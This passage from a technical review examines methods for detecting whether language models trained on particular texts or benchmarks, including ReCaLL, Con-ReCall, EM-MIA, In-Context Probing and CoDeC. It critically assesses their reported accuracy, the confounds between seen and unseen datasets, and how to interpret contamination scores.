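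Their remedy, EM-MIA, estimates which texts are seen and which make good prefixes at the same time. It is modelled on expectation maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two unknowns and uses the current guess about one to improve the guess about the other. It works as follows:

1. Give every text a provisional score with an existing detector, such as Min-K%++, and label the upper half "seen".
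2. Use each text in turn as a one-text prefix and compute the ReCaLL scores of all the texts. Rate the prefix by how well these scores separate the provisional labels.
3. Good prefixes are usually unseen, so replace each text's provisional score with the negative of its rating as a prefix.
4. Relabel the texts and repeat, ten times in the main experiments.

For 1,000 texts this takes about a million measurements, which later rounds can reuse. On WIKIMIA the average AUC rose to between 96.9% and 98.2%, without any known labels.

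One weakness of the procedure for benchmark audits is that it assumes the model has seen about half the texts. If a model had trained on every item or on none, the first step would still label half of them "seen". In one run with a different set-up, the AUC fell almost to zero, which means that the method had separated the two groups but swapped their labels. The method is good at splitting a mixed collection in two, but the split does not show which half the model trained on, or whether the halves differ because of exposure.

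### When only the similarity of the texts changes

Kim and colleagues also built a test set, OLMoMIA, that shows how much these methods depend on differences between the seen and unseen texts. The seen texts come from the first 100,000 training steps of OLMo 7B, and the unseen ones from after step 400,000. The tested models are snapshots saved between those two points. Kim and colleagues grouped the texts into clusters by meaning and chose clusters that were far apart (Easy), moderately far apart (Medium) or close together (Hard). For another version (Random), they chose texts without regard to meaning. Each version has 500 seen and 500 unseen texts for each text length.

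| Version | ReCaLL with known unseen prefix, 64 / 128 tokens | EM-MIA, 64 / 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.1% / 75.5% | 99.8% / 97.4% |
| Medium | 71.8% / 81.2% | 98.3% / 99.8% |
| Random | 50.4% / 50.0% | 51.4% / 50.9% |
| Hard | 50.5% / 53.2% | 47.2% / 50.2% |

The models are the same in every row, and the seen texts come from the same stretch of training. The rows differ in how far apart the seen and unseen texts are in meaning, and when that difference is small, both methods perform at about chance. Kim and colleagues defend the easier versions as plausible, since an auditor's texts may well differ from the training data. But in those versions, a high AUC cannot show that the model remembers anything.

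*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that texts matched by meaning can still differ in wording, and most detectors respond to wording. The researchers matched seen and unseen texts from OLMo 2's training stages by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, until a classifier based on word counts did no better than chance at telling them apart. Of 15 detectors that need no labelled examples, the zlib score did best, with an average AUC of 68%. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, AUCs changed by up to 42 percentage points.

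### Con-ReCall: contrasting two prefixes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Con-ReCall*, add a second prefix made of seen texts. Their score is

[LL(x given unseen prefix) − γ · LL(x given seen prefix)] / LL(x),

where γ sets the weight of the seen prefix. With γ = 0, the formula reduces to ReCaLL. Suppose that a seen prefix leaves the seen item from the first example at −2.0 but lowers the unseen one from −3.0 to −3.3. With γ = 0.5, the seen item scores (−2.4 + 1.0) / −2.0 = 0.70, and the unseen item (−3.1 + 1.65) / −3.0 ≈ 0.48. The gap between them is now about 0.22, up from 0.17 with ReCaLL.

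Wang and colleagues tested four models on WIKIMIA with seven texts in each prefix and reported the best of ten values of γ. Con-ReCall's average AUC was between 95.7% and 97.7%, compared with 88.4% to 91.1% for ReCaLL. Most of the gain depended on having real seen texts. For auditors without any, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe seven historical events, cut the descriptions short and had the tested model complete them. With these substitutes, AUCs on Pythia 6.9B were 87.5% to 91.8%, about one point or less above ReCaLL. On the harder version of MIMIR, Con-ReCall averaged only 55.0% to 57.1%, within a point of ReCaLL.

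Wang and colleagues added the second prefix because similar text in front raises a model's confidence and dissimilar text lowers it. The same effect makes WIKIMIA results hard to interpret. They also found that paraphrasing the test texts did not hurt detection. On the shortest texts, Con-ReCall's AUC for Pythia 6.9B was 96.0% with the original wording and 97.1% with paraphrases. They count this as robustness, and a detector that also catches paraphrased benchmark items would be useful. But if the method detected memorized wording, paraphrasing should weaken the signal at least a little. The result fits better with a method that responds to what the texts are about.

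Later methods still use an unseen prefix. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the probability of each word so that both scores can be used with services that return only text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that its detector is still sensitive to which unseen texts make up the prefix.

### In-Context Probing: how much is left to learn

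Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison between context and training in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They define an item's optimization gap as its current loss minus its loss after one more training step. Training reduces loss quickly at first and then more slowly, so another step should reduce the loss only slightly on an item the model has already trained on.

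They checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two passes over HealthCareMagic, a set of medical questions and answers. They then trained it briefly on a mixture of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen items. The average loss fell by 0.368 for the unseen items and 0.125 for the seen ones.

In-Context Probing estimates the gap without any training. It places a related example before the question and measures how much the model's confidence in the reference answer rises. It repeats this with several examples and keeps the largest rise, which counts as a sign of exposure if it is small. ReCaLL instead uses a large loss of confidence after an unhelpful prefix as the sign of exposure. With both methods, the signed change in confidence should be lower for seen items.

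Context is only a rough substitute for a training step. On HealthCareMagic, the drop in loss from context had a rank correlation of 0.547 (1 would mean the same ordering) with the drop from a real training step. The correlation often vanished when the examples were unrelated.

Lu and colleagues tested two sources of examples. One version retrieves similar question-answer pairs from a public dataset. The other uses variants of the item itself, such as the same question with an answer written by another model or with parts of the answer masked. They fine-tuned three models on each of three datasets and kept a random part of each dataset out of training. A word-based classifier was close to guessing on these splits, so the unseen items come close to a matched clean reference. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the AUCs were:

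| Method | HealthCareMagic | MedInstruct (medical instructions) | CNN-DM (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 77.0% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| ReCaLL | 84.7% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| In-Context Probing, public examples | 82.7% | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| In-Context Probing, variants of the item | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |

This is better evidence than WIKIMIA that confidence shifts can reveal exposure, because topic and date cannot explain the results. ReCaLL's advantage over the average loss on HealthCareMagic also held for the other two models, but it had little or no advantage on the other datasets. However, the exposure was heavy, because training ended with two full passes over a small dataset. In another test on fine-tuned models, *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of roughly 56% to 58% for ReCaLL and Con-ReCall, about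 the same as for the average loss.

In-Context Probing also depends on how well a model learns from context. On Pythia 2.8B, the version with item variants reached 84.5% on CNN-DM, below the 85.1% for average loss. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's weaker in-context learning.

### From one item to a whole dataset

When Lu and colleagues replaced the public examples with held-out items from HealthCareMagic itself, the AUC for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 82.7% to 94.3%. An auditor testing a whole benchmark always has examples from the same dataset, because any item can serve as context for another. CoDeC uses benchmark items in this way and does not need to know beforehand which texts are unseen.

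ReCaLL puts the same unseen prefix before seen and unseen items. When the context instead comes from the suspect benchmark, the context and target are both seen if the model trained on the whole benchmark, and both unseen if it trained on none of it. Wang and colleagues tested both cases on WIKIMIA and found that putting seen text before seen text barely changed the model's confidence, while putting unseen text before unseen text raised it.

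Pooling many items reduces noise, but it does not remove an effect that all the items share. For instance, if a benchmark's questions have little in common, one question may do little to help the model predict the next, whether or not the model has seen them. Lu and colleagues could hold topic and style constant by splitting one dataset at random. But two different benchmarks nearly always differ in more than exposure, so an auditor also has to estimate what score the suspect benchmark would have received from a model that never saw it.

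## Placing other items of the same benchmark before each item: CoDeC

CoDeC tests a whole benchmark and needs no other text. A tester measures the model's confidence in each item alone, then again with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which the added item lowers the model's confidence. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict other items from that dataset, so a high score counts as a sign that the model has been exposed to the benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues at NVIDIA presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In their tests, seen datasets scored higher than unseen ones almost without exception (AUC 99.9%).

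### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model an item x alone and record its confidence in x.
2. Draw another item at random from the same dataset and put it before x, with two line breaks between them. Record the confidence in the tokens of x only.
3. Repeat step 2 with five different random draws, average the results and subtract the confidence from step 1. The difference is the confidence shift, Δ(x).
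4. Do this for every item and compute the percentage of items with a negative shift.

If c₁ to c₅ are the five context examples and confidence(x | c) is the confidence in x when c comes first, then

Δ(x) = (1/5) · Σ confidence(x | cₖ) − confidence(x).

For a dataset of N items,

CoDeC score = 100% · (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N.

In their main experiments, Zawalski and colleagues took 1,000 random items from each dataset. They cut books and long articles into pieces of 600 characters and treated each piece as an item. They left the first ten tokens of x out of both averages, because the switch from one text to another affects those tokens most. Putting several examples before x instead of one separates seen and unseen datasets more clearly but takes more computation.

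The model generates no text during the test. It processes each item once alone and five times with context, so 1,000 items take 6,000 passes through the model. NVIDIA's *codec*, the released version of the test, also defaults to 1,000 items and five context draws per item. It comes with 27 tasks, including separate ones for the training and test splits of GSM8K. It works only with services that continue plain text, not with chat services, which wrap the text in a conversation format. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which compares ways of getting models to reason, uses CoDeC to check whether its benchmarks had leaked into the models' training data.

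### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has five items, with these invented results:

| Item | Confidence alone | Average confidence with context | Shift | Lower with context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.10 | −1.60 | +0.50 | No |
| B | −1.80 | −1.82 | −0.02 | Yes |
| C | −2.50 | −2.51 | −0.01 | Yes |
| D | −1.40 | −1.43 | −0.03 | Yes |
| E | −3.00 | −2.40 | +0.60 | No |

Three of the five shifts are negative, so the CoDeC score is 60%. The average shift is +0.21, so context helped the model a good deal overall. The score does not reflect this because it discards the size of each shift. If items B, C and D had each lost 1.0 instead of a few hundredths, the score would still be 60%.

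A threshold on the average shift would have to be set separately for each model, because some models respond more strongly to context than others. Discarding the size of the shifts avoids this, and it also keeps a few items with very large shifts from dominating the score. But the score then can't distinguish a strong effect from a weak but consistent one. If context makes no real difference, small random shifts will be negative about half the time, so a score near 50% does not mean that the model has seen half the items.

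Within a single item, the size of each shift still matters, because the tester averages the five draws before checking the sign. If one draw raises the confidence by 0.30 and the other four lower it by 0.05 each, the average is +0.02 and the item counts as unexposed.

### How precise a score is

Zawalski and colleagues point out that each item can be treated like a coin flip, which makes the sampling error easy to estimate. If a fraction p of a very large set of similar items would show a negative shift, the standard error of the score from N of them is

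√(p(1 − p) / N).

| Items | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 90% | 95% range around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 47% to 53% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 40% to 60% |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points | 32% to 68% |

One year of AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition whose problems are a popular benchmark, has 30 problems. A score of 70% on one year has a 95% range of roughly 54% to 86%. The difference between two scores on independent sets of 30 problems has a standard error of up to 13 points. Comparing two models on the same 30 problems may be more precise, because the peculiarities of those problems tend to affect both scores similarly.

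The paper also reports how much scores vary with the random choice of context examples. Zawalski and colleagues scored five seen and five unseen datasets on Pythia 1.4B five times. They found the scores stable with about 100 items, and with 1,000 items they put the variation due to the choice of contexts below 1%. This is how much a score would change if a tester repeated the procedure on the same benchmark, not how much it would change with different items. For AIME, a tester could use hundreds of context draws and get a stable score that is still based on only 30 problems.

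The coin-flip estimate is somewhat optimistic for many datasets because it assumes that items are independent. Consecutive pieces of one book, or several questions about one passage, are likely to shift in the same direction, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 unrelated items. Neither calculation includes the largest source of error, which is that some datasets score higher than others even when no model has seen them.

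### Why context might lower confidence in seen items

The effect is visible in individual tokens. Zawalski and colleagues took a GSM8K problem about the number of boys and girls in a class, which Pythia 1.4B had not seen in training, and put a problem about ticket prices before it. The topics are unrelated, but both are short word problems that end in a question, and most tokens of the class problem became more probable. They then took a physics abstract about trapping ultracold atoms from Pythia's training data and put an abstract about a trapped ion before it. The two abstracts share a field, a vocabulary and a format, yet nearly every token of the ultracold atoms abstract became less probable. The same pattern held on average across all items of the two datasets, and for a second pair: IFEval, an unseen benchmark of instructions with checkable requirements, and Wikipedia, which was in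 the training data.

These comparisons show that the datasets differ, but not that exposure caused the difference. Word problems resemble one another more than physics abstracts do, so a random example may help more with them, whatever the training data. Abstracts written after the model's training would have been a good control. A better one is to keep the dataset the same and change only the exposure. Zawalski and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on datasets, and the scores rose above 90%. Exposure can therefore cause high scores, at least when it is recent and concentrated. The team suggests four overlapping reasons why.

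One explanation is that the model already knows the dataset's style, vocabulary and unstated conventions. In the paper's analogy, a mathematician who has solved every past International Mathematical Olympiad problem would gain less from access to old problems during the contest than an equally able mathematician who had never seen one. To support this explanation, the team mapped how strongly Pythia 410M's predictions depended on each earlier token in three GSM8K problems, before and after two passes of fine-tuning on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, the predictions drew on many tokens, including some in the context examples. Afterwards, they depended heavily on a few informative tokens in the current problem and hardly at all on the context. Most of the change happened in the first steps of fine-tuning.

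Three problems are a small sample, and two passes over one benchmark alone may affect a model differently from a single copy in a web corpus. But the maps fit the idea that a model gains little from examples of a familiar dataset. They fit less well with the idea that the context strongly interferes with what the model has memorized, since the fine-tuned model mostly ignored the context.

A related explanation is the idea behind In-Context Probing, that context acts like a short round of fine-tuning, from which a model learns little about a dataset it has already trained on. To test the analogy, Zawalski and colleagues compared the effect of adding up to four context examples with that of up to 60 steps of actual fine-tuning. Both raised the model's confidence on GSM8K, which it had not seen, with diminishing gains. On text from the Pile, which the model had trained on, they describe an initial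 drop in confidence and then a slow recovery, again with both methods. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) of about 0.00003, the curves for context and fine-tuning almost coincided.

That match is only suggestive, because the curves coincided at just one of the five learning rates the team tried, which ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Two processes can also produce similar curves for different reasons. The matched test by Lu and colleagues is better evidence that the effects of context and training are related, though only loosely.

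The model's familiarity with the style doesn't explain why its confidence *falls*, and neither does having nothing left to learn. If the context were merely useless, the shifts should scatter around zero and the score should be about 50%. Most seen datasets scored above 80%, so something must also push the confidence down.

Zawalski and colleagues' third suggestion is that training leaves the model in a narrow minimum of the loss for seen data, so that almost any change makes its predictions worse. They give no equation, but a standard approximation expresses the idea. If the context acts like a small change δ to the model's parameters, the loss changes by about

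g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. On an unseen dataset the slope is steep and the change goes downhill, so the first term is negative and usually larger than the second. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero. Only the second term remains, and it is positive, so the loss rises, and it rises more in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

The team did not measure the curvature. Their evidence is that fine-tuning quickly lowered confidence on training data even with small steps, while confidence on unseen data improved even with large ones. This could also happen without any memorized items. A model trained on the Pile has to fit many kinds of text at once, and a few more steps on some of them may worsen its fit to the rest. A model also probably doesn't reach the bottom of a valley for each text it has seen. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model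 still improved with further training on items it had already trained on twice, though the further training included those items.

The last suggestion is that context disturbs recall. A model may reproduce a memorized text well when it stands alone, but less well when another memorized text before it triggers competing continuations. The text's position could have a similar effect, whatever the context contains. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with book passages repeated between 1 and 128 times. The models recited a passage best when the prompt began with the opening tokens of the training sequence. Recitation dropped sharply if the prompt started even slightly later in the passage, and longer prompts made up for only part of the loss. Putting an item before a benchmark question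 also moves the question away from the start of the input, so a model might lose a cue it had relied on for recall.

This account probably applies best to fine-tuning in which each item begins its own training sequence. In pretraining, a benchmark item is usually in the middle of a long sequence, so even the baseline measurement does not recreate its original position. Xu and colleagues found no exact recitation of 50 tokens or more for passages that appeared fewer than eight times, so exact recall is unlikely to explain much of CoDeC's high scores on web text that a model has probably seen only once or a few times.

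### Useful and useless context

Experiments that change only the context suggest a simpler explanation. Text placed before an item can raise the model's confidence by giving information about what follows, or lower it by leading the model to expect something else. CoDeC scores depend on which effect is larger. If the model has already seen the dataset, the information is no longer new, but the example can still mislead the model about the specific item that follows.

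Zawalski and colleagues varied the usefulness of the context by choosing examples either at random or by similarity to the target. They scored text from the Pile, which the model had seen, and MMLU, which they treat as unseen. For MMLU they also drew the context from other datasets, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Items scored | Source of context | Random example | Most similar example |
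|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (seen) | The Pile | 83.7% | 52.8% |
| MMLU (unseen) | MMLU | 37.2% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (unseen) | MATH-500 | 38.5% | 23.7% |
| MMLU (unseen) | The Pile | 84.7% | 44.5% |

Only the first two rows are true CoDeC scores, since the others take the context from a different dataset. The last row shows most clearly that confidence can fall without memorization, just because the context doesn't help the model. With a random piece of the Pile in front, the model lost confidence on unseen MMLU questions about as often as it did on seen Pile text placed after other Pile text.

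Disturbed recall may still contribute. If it does, the same useless text should lower the model's confidence in seen items more than in unseen items of the same kind. ReCaLL relies on such a difference, but in the matched test by Lu and colleagues it clearly beat the average loss on only one of three datasets. Wang and colleagues found that seen text barely changes the model's confidence in other seen text, which also fits a lack of useful information better than disturbed recall.

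A high score would be evidence that the model had trained on the items themselves if it came from disturbed recall. If it comes from a lack of new information, it only shows that the model is familiar with items of that kind, which it could have learned from the training split, from synthetic questions or from another benchmark in the same format. Zawalski and colleagues accept that the score does not indicate strict membership in the training data. They regard the sensitivity to related data as useful, because specialized training of this sort can also inflate benchmark results. But it is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know whether a developer trained on the test questions. When Zarzecki and colleagues applied CoDeC to OLMo 2, two benchmarks that the model had not trained on scored only slightly lower than GSM8K, whose training split was in its training data.

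### Dataset properties that move the score

The same two effects make it possible to build datasets that score high or low regardless of exposure. Zawalski and colleagues tested four small models on several of them:

| Dataset | Pythia 1.4B | RWKV-4 430M | OLMo 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text repeated, seen or unseen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same with random noise added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
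| Random sequences of words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture of four unrelated sources | 41% | 55% | 37% | 57% |

If every item is a copy of the same text, the context contains the text to be predicted, so confidence rises even if the model memorized that text in training. Adding a random word to each copy makes that word hard to predict, but the gain in confidence on the other words outweighs the loss. Even random word sequences score 0%, apparently because one such sequence is enough to show the model that the next text will be random too.

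Real benchmarks are rarely this repetitive. When the team reduced a set of 128 Wikipedia texts to eight different texts repeated 16 times each, Pythia's score hardly changed. Only stronger repetition lowered it noticeably. Near-duplicates would matter more if a tester chose the most similar item as context. In WinoGrande, for example, the most similar item would usually be the twin sentence, so the score would probably be close to zero for any model.

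Diversity within a benchmark is a more practical concern, because it can raise the score. The mixture in the last row combined IFEval, a computer's system log, GSM8K and the transcript of a meeting. Each scored below 20% alone, but together they scored between 37% and 57%. If the sources contribute equally, three out of four random examples come from a different source than the target and are of little use as context. MMLU has a milder form of this problem, because a question about law may follow one about chemistry. In the earlier table, a random MMLU question was hardly more useful as context than a MATH-500 problem. This mix of subjects probably explains much of MMLU's score of 37% in a model that had not seen it.

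Zawalski and colleagues found scores from 0% to about 60% on unseen datasets. They measured each dataset's diversity by converting its texts into numerical vectors and computing how widely the vectors spread. Diversity correlated with the score, but not closely enough to explain the differences in scores. Similarity to the training data also seems to matter. Amazon product reviews, news articles and *Colonial Memories*, a book that Project Gutenberg added after the models' training, had some of the highest scores among the unseen datasets, and the models had seen many other reviews, news articles and old books. Zawalski and colleagues call this partial contamination, though it does not involve training on a benchmark's items or close variants of them.

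Choosing similar examples as context would reduce the effect of diversity. It lowered the scores of both datasets in the first table and widened the gap between them from 46.5 to 52.3 points. But the tester would have to choose a similarity measure, and the usual thresholds would no longer apply, since the seen text scored only 52.8%. Zawalski and colleagues kept random examples for simplicity, and they suggest that more context examples may also help.

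The CoDeC paper argues that artificial datasets do not threaten the method in practice, because the tester chooses the data and a developer cannot change it to hide contamination. This is true of deliberate evasion, but it does not help an auditor whose benchmark happens to be very diverse or very uniform.

### Labels and whitespace

Formatting can lower a score even when the model has seen the text. Suppose a tester adds "Question:" and "Answer:" to items that appeared in training without these labels. The model doesn't expect the labels when an item stands alone, but it predicts them better after seeing them in a context example, so its confidence rises for a reason unrelated to the benchmark's content. According to Zawalski and colleagues, unfamiliar labels may also disrupt the model's recall of the text around them, and changes in whitespace have a similar effect. Skipping the first ten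 tokens excludes a short label at the start of an item, but not answer labels or option letters further on.

They therefore recommend scoring only text that would certainly have appeared in the training data, such as the question without instructions, labels or answer. Leaving out uncertain parts does little harm. After they fine-tuned Pythia on MMLU, the scores stayed high even when they cut the test items to random pieces a quarter of the original length.

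Like LogProber, a CoDeC score computed from questions alone, as recommended, could miss training on the answers. A high score also does not mean that accuracy is inflated, because the model may recognize the questions without having seen their answers.

### How to read a score

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence. Nearly all the training datasets they tested scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen datasets scored below 60%. They consider scores from 60% to 80% ambiguous, because partial contamination or training on related data could produce them. On their project page, they extend the ambiguous range down to 40%, so a score of 50% would be ambiguous rather than no evidence of contamination.

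The ranges summarize where the tested datasets fell, and they have no known false-positive rate. For models trained on the Pile, the team used 24 unseen datasets. Even if none of them scored above 80% and they were a random sample of all the datasets an auditor might test, a true false-positive rate of up to about 12% would be compatible with that result. The team suggests loosely treating the score as a probability of contamination, but acknowledges that this has no firm basis. It is better not to treat it that way, because the probability would also depend on how common contamination is among the models and benchmarks in question, which the score does not take into account.

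Because datasets differ so much, Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing several models on the same benchmark. Suppose four models score 44%, 45%, 48% and 79%. The first three scores suggest that about 45% is normal for this benchmark, so the fourth model stands out even though its score is below the 80% threshold. If all four had scored near 45%, the benchmark's diversity would probably explain the scores. The models should be similar in size and architecture, and at least one should be known not to have seen the benchmark, such as a model older than the benchmark.

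The clean model is essential because if every developer trained on the same leaked benchmark, all their models might score 79% and none would stand out. But an older model is not an ideal reference, because the rest of its training data also differs from that of newer models. A new model trained on millions of exam-style questions may gain less from an MMLU example than Pythia does, even if it has never seen MMLU. Scores also tend to be slightly lower for larger models in the same family.

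A tester should also run the suspect model on a few datasets that it cannot have seen, such as newly written text. This would show whether the model's confidence falls after almost any context. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B behaved this way and scored above 99% on every dataset. A tester who looked at only one benchmark would have taken that score as strong evidence of contamination.

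## Testing CoDeC on models whose training corpora are public

To check whether CoDeC scores track exposure, Zawalski and colleagues computed them for 13 models with public training data. Eight were trained on the Pile: three sizes of Pythia, two of GPT-Neo (an earlier EleutherAI family) and three of RWKV-4, a recurrent network. Two OLMo models were trained on Dolma. The other three, NVIDIA's Nemotron models, were trained on Nemotron-CC, which comes largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models range from 410 million to 56 billion parameters.

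The seen datasets are samples from parts of each corpus. The Pile models have ten, including Wikipedia, arXiv papers, GitHub code, Hacker News discussions and general web pages. The 24 unseen datasets appeared after the Pile or never became public. Fourteen are benchmarks, such as GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME. The rest are three books that Project Gutenberg added in 2025, a collection of news articles, Amazon reviews, a web article on the war in Ukraine, and four private texts: a project document, a meeting transcript, a system log and a Slack channel. The newer models had fewer unseen datasets because fewer benchmarks came out after their training data.

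The team gave each dataset one score per method and computed the AUC over datasets:

| Models | CoDeC | Average loss | Min-K% | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Pile models | 99.6–100% | 75.0–77.3% | 75.4–83.5% | 90.8–92.7% |
| Two OLMo models | 100% | 64.8–65.6% | 71.9–72.7% | 78.1–80.5% |
| Three Nemotron models | 100% | 80.0–83.7% | 73.3–97.6% | 88.0–98.2% |
| All 13 together | 99.9% | 75.7% | 78.5% | 89.6% |

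An AUC of 100% means that every seen dataset scored higher than every unseen one, even if only slightly. Ten seen and 24 unseen datasets make 240 pairs, and the only result below 100%, for the largest RWKV-4 model, corresponds to one pair in the wrong order. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if the scores were unrelated to the labels, the ten seen datasets would fill the top ten places about once in 131 million tries.

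However, the 13 models provide much less evidence than 13 independent tests would. They produced nearly 400 scores from only 52 datasets, and no dataset is seen by one model and unseen by another. If GSM8K scores low because one word problem helps a model predict the next, it will score low in all eight Pile models, and each low score will look like evidence that CoDeC recognizes unseen data. Zawalski and colleagues did find that most datasets score about the same in every Pile model. The extra models show that the result does not depend on one architecture or size, but they add little evidence that exposure causes the difference in scores.

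Many of the 52 datasets are also closely related. Sixteen of the 28 seen datasets come from Common Crawl or Wikipedia. The unseen datasets include two years of AIME and two versions each of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and RewardBench, which tests models that grade answers.

### What else differs between the seen and unseen datasets

The seen and unseen datasets differ in date, source and type of text as well as in exposure. Most of the seen datasets are broad collections by many authors. Of the 24 unseen datasets, 14 are benchmarks, often with a fixed format, and eight consist of pieces of a single book, article, conversation or log. One piece of a book canName characters who appear in the next, and one line of a system log shows the layout of the others. Context should therefore raise a model's confidence on these datasets whether or not it has seen them. The other two, news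 articles and Amazon reviews, are broad collections like most of the seen datasets. They and one of the books had the highest scores of all the unseen datasets.

Uniformity does not fully explain the scores, because three of the seen Pile datasets are also fairly uniform: Wikipedia articles about music, licence notices from GitHub, and DM Mathematics, a large set of machine-generated exercises. In seven of the eight Pile models, all three scored above every unseen dataset, which is evidence that training affects the score. But the models had read both the tested items and a great deal of other text of the same kinds, and either could have produced the high scores.

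Testing unseen text of the same kind as the training data would separate these explanations. The team took its Pile samples from MIMIR, which also contains held-out text from the same sources, but did not include that text among the unseen datasets. When Zarzecki and colleagues later scored both training and held-out text from four parts of the Pile, CoDeC flagged both. The sample of 2024 web pages used as a seen dataset for Nemotron could also serve as a control. Models trained on the Pile cannot have trained on those pages, so a high score from Pythia would have to come from familiarity with web text in general.

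According to Braun, comparing texts from before and after a cutoff date cannot provide a matched clean reference, and neither can comparing texts from different sources. The CoDeC test combines both kinds of comparison.

### The same problem in research on single items

Researchers had already met this problem when they tried to detect whether a model had been trained on a single text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, built MIMIR and used it to test five detectors on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For six of the seven Pile sources, no detector reached an AUC of 60%. On the seventh, GitHub code, AUCs went up to 72%.

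They then kept the seen Wikipedia texts and changed only the unseen ones. With Pythia 12B, the AUCs were:

| Unseen Wikipedia texts | Average loss | Min-K% | zlib | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out text from the Pile | 51.6% | 51.7% | 52.4% | 57.9% |
| Articles created from August 2023 on | 68.0% | 71.9% | 60.7% | 79.6% |
| Held-out text with little overlap with the training data | 66.6% | 64.4% | 63.1% | 67.7% |

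The model had memorized the seen texts no better in the second row than in the first, so the higher AUCs come from the newer unseen texts. In the third row, Duan and colleagues kept only held-out texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. This filter removes partly seen texts, but it also selects unusual ones. Duan and colleagues suggest that the results in the first row are weak because the models made only about one training pass over a huge corpus, and because ordinary texts overlap so much that the line between seen and unseen is blurred. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also occur in the training data.

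Much of the success that earlier papers reported does not require a language model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested simple "blind" methods, which use only the texts, on eight published test sets and beat the best published detector on every one. On WIKIMIA, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen texts, the best published detector found 43.2% of the seen texts, a word-based classifier found 94.7%, and checking the latest date mentioned in each text found 52.3%.

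Careful matching did not always help. One test set contained only Project Gutenberg books first published between 1850 and 1910, in both the seen and unseen groups. But Gutenberg had changed its standard preface between the two collection dates, for instance by ending links in ".html" instead of ".htm". A blind method that picked up such details found 55.1% of the seen books while wrongly flagging 1% of the unseen ones. The best detector found 18.8% at the same error rate. Even without the preface, the wording of the books was enough to find 16.6%. ArXiv papers and math word problems differ far more than these two groups of books did.

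In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new detectors whose tests relied on texts collected after the model's release. A word-based classifier beat guessing on every such test set they could obtain, with AUCs from 60% to over 99%. On random splits of the Pile, its AUC stayed between 48% and 55%. They then ran nine detectors, five of them recent, on the parts of MIMIR where the classifier was also near chance, and none did significantly better than guessing on Pythia 6.9B. The older test sets are still used, though. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, from January 2026, reports results on WIKIMIA and a newer version of it.

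The cleanest comparison so far uses the order of training. Because developers shuffle the data, the texts a model is trained on just before and just after a given step come from the same distribution. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the step-400,000 checkpoint of OLMo 7B, with texts from earlier steps as the seen group and texts from steps 401,000 to 452,000 as the unseen group. It treats Pythia in the same way. Kim and colleagues had already built OLMoMIA on this principle, but *CheckMIABench* also confirms that blind classifiers can't tell the two groups apart, with AUCs between 49% and 51%. The detectors did hardly better: six scored between 48.7% and 51.3% on five sizes of Pythia, and five scored between 49.0% and 52.1% on OLMo.

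### What the precedent implies for CoDeC

Detection may still work on whole datasets when results on single items are near chance, because pooling many items can reveal a weak signal. Unlike a word-based classifier, CoDeC is not trained to separate the two groups, so a difference between the texts can help it only if that difference happens to push the scores in the right direction. Unfortunately, the usefulness of context is one such difference.

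The zlib baseline's results suggest that the CoDeC comparison was an easy test of whether a method detects exposure, although CoDeC clearly does better than zlib. When Duan and colleagues drew seen and unseen texts from the whole Pile, zlib's AUC on Pythia 12B was 51.5%. In the CoDeC test, it was 92.3% on a Pythia model of the same size. Pooling cannot explain this jump. If item scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 51.5% means that exposure moves the average score by about a twentieth of the standard deviation between items. The average scores for arXiv and GSM8K almost certainly differ by much more than that, and pooling doesn't remove such differences. Most of zlib's 92.3% must therefore come from differences between the kinds of text in the two groups.

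The results from *CheckMIABench* also allow a rough estimate of how much exposure to particular items could add to a CoDeC score. ReCaLL, the tested detector most like CoDeC, had an AUC of 52.1% on OLMo 7B. For a yes-or-no sign such as a drop in confidence,

AUC = 50% + ½ · (percentage of seen items with the sign − percentage of unseen items with it).

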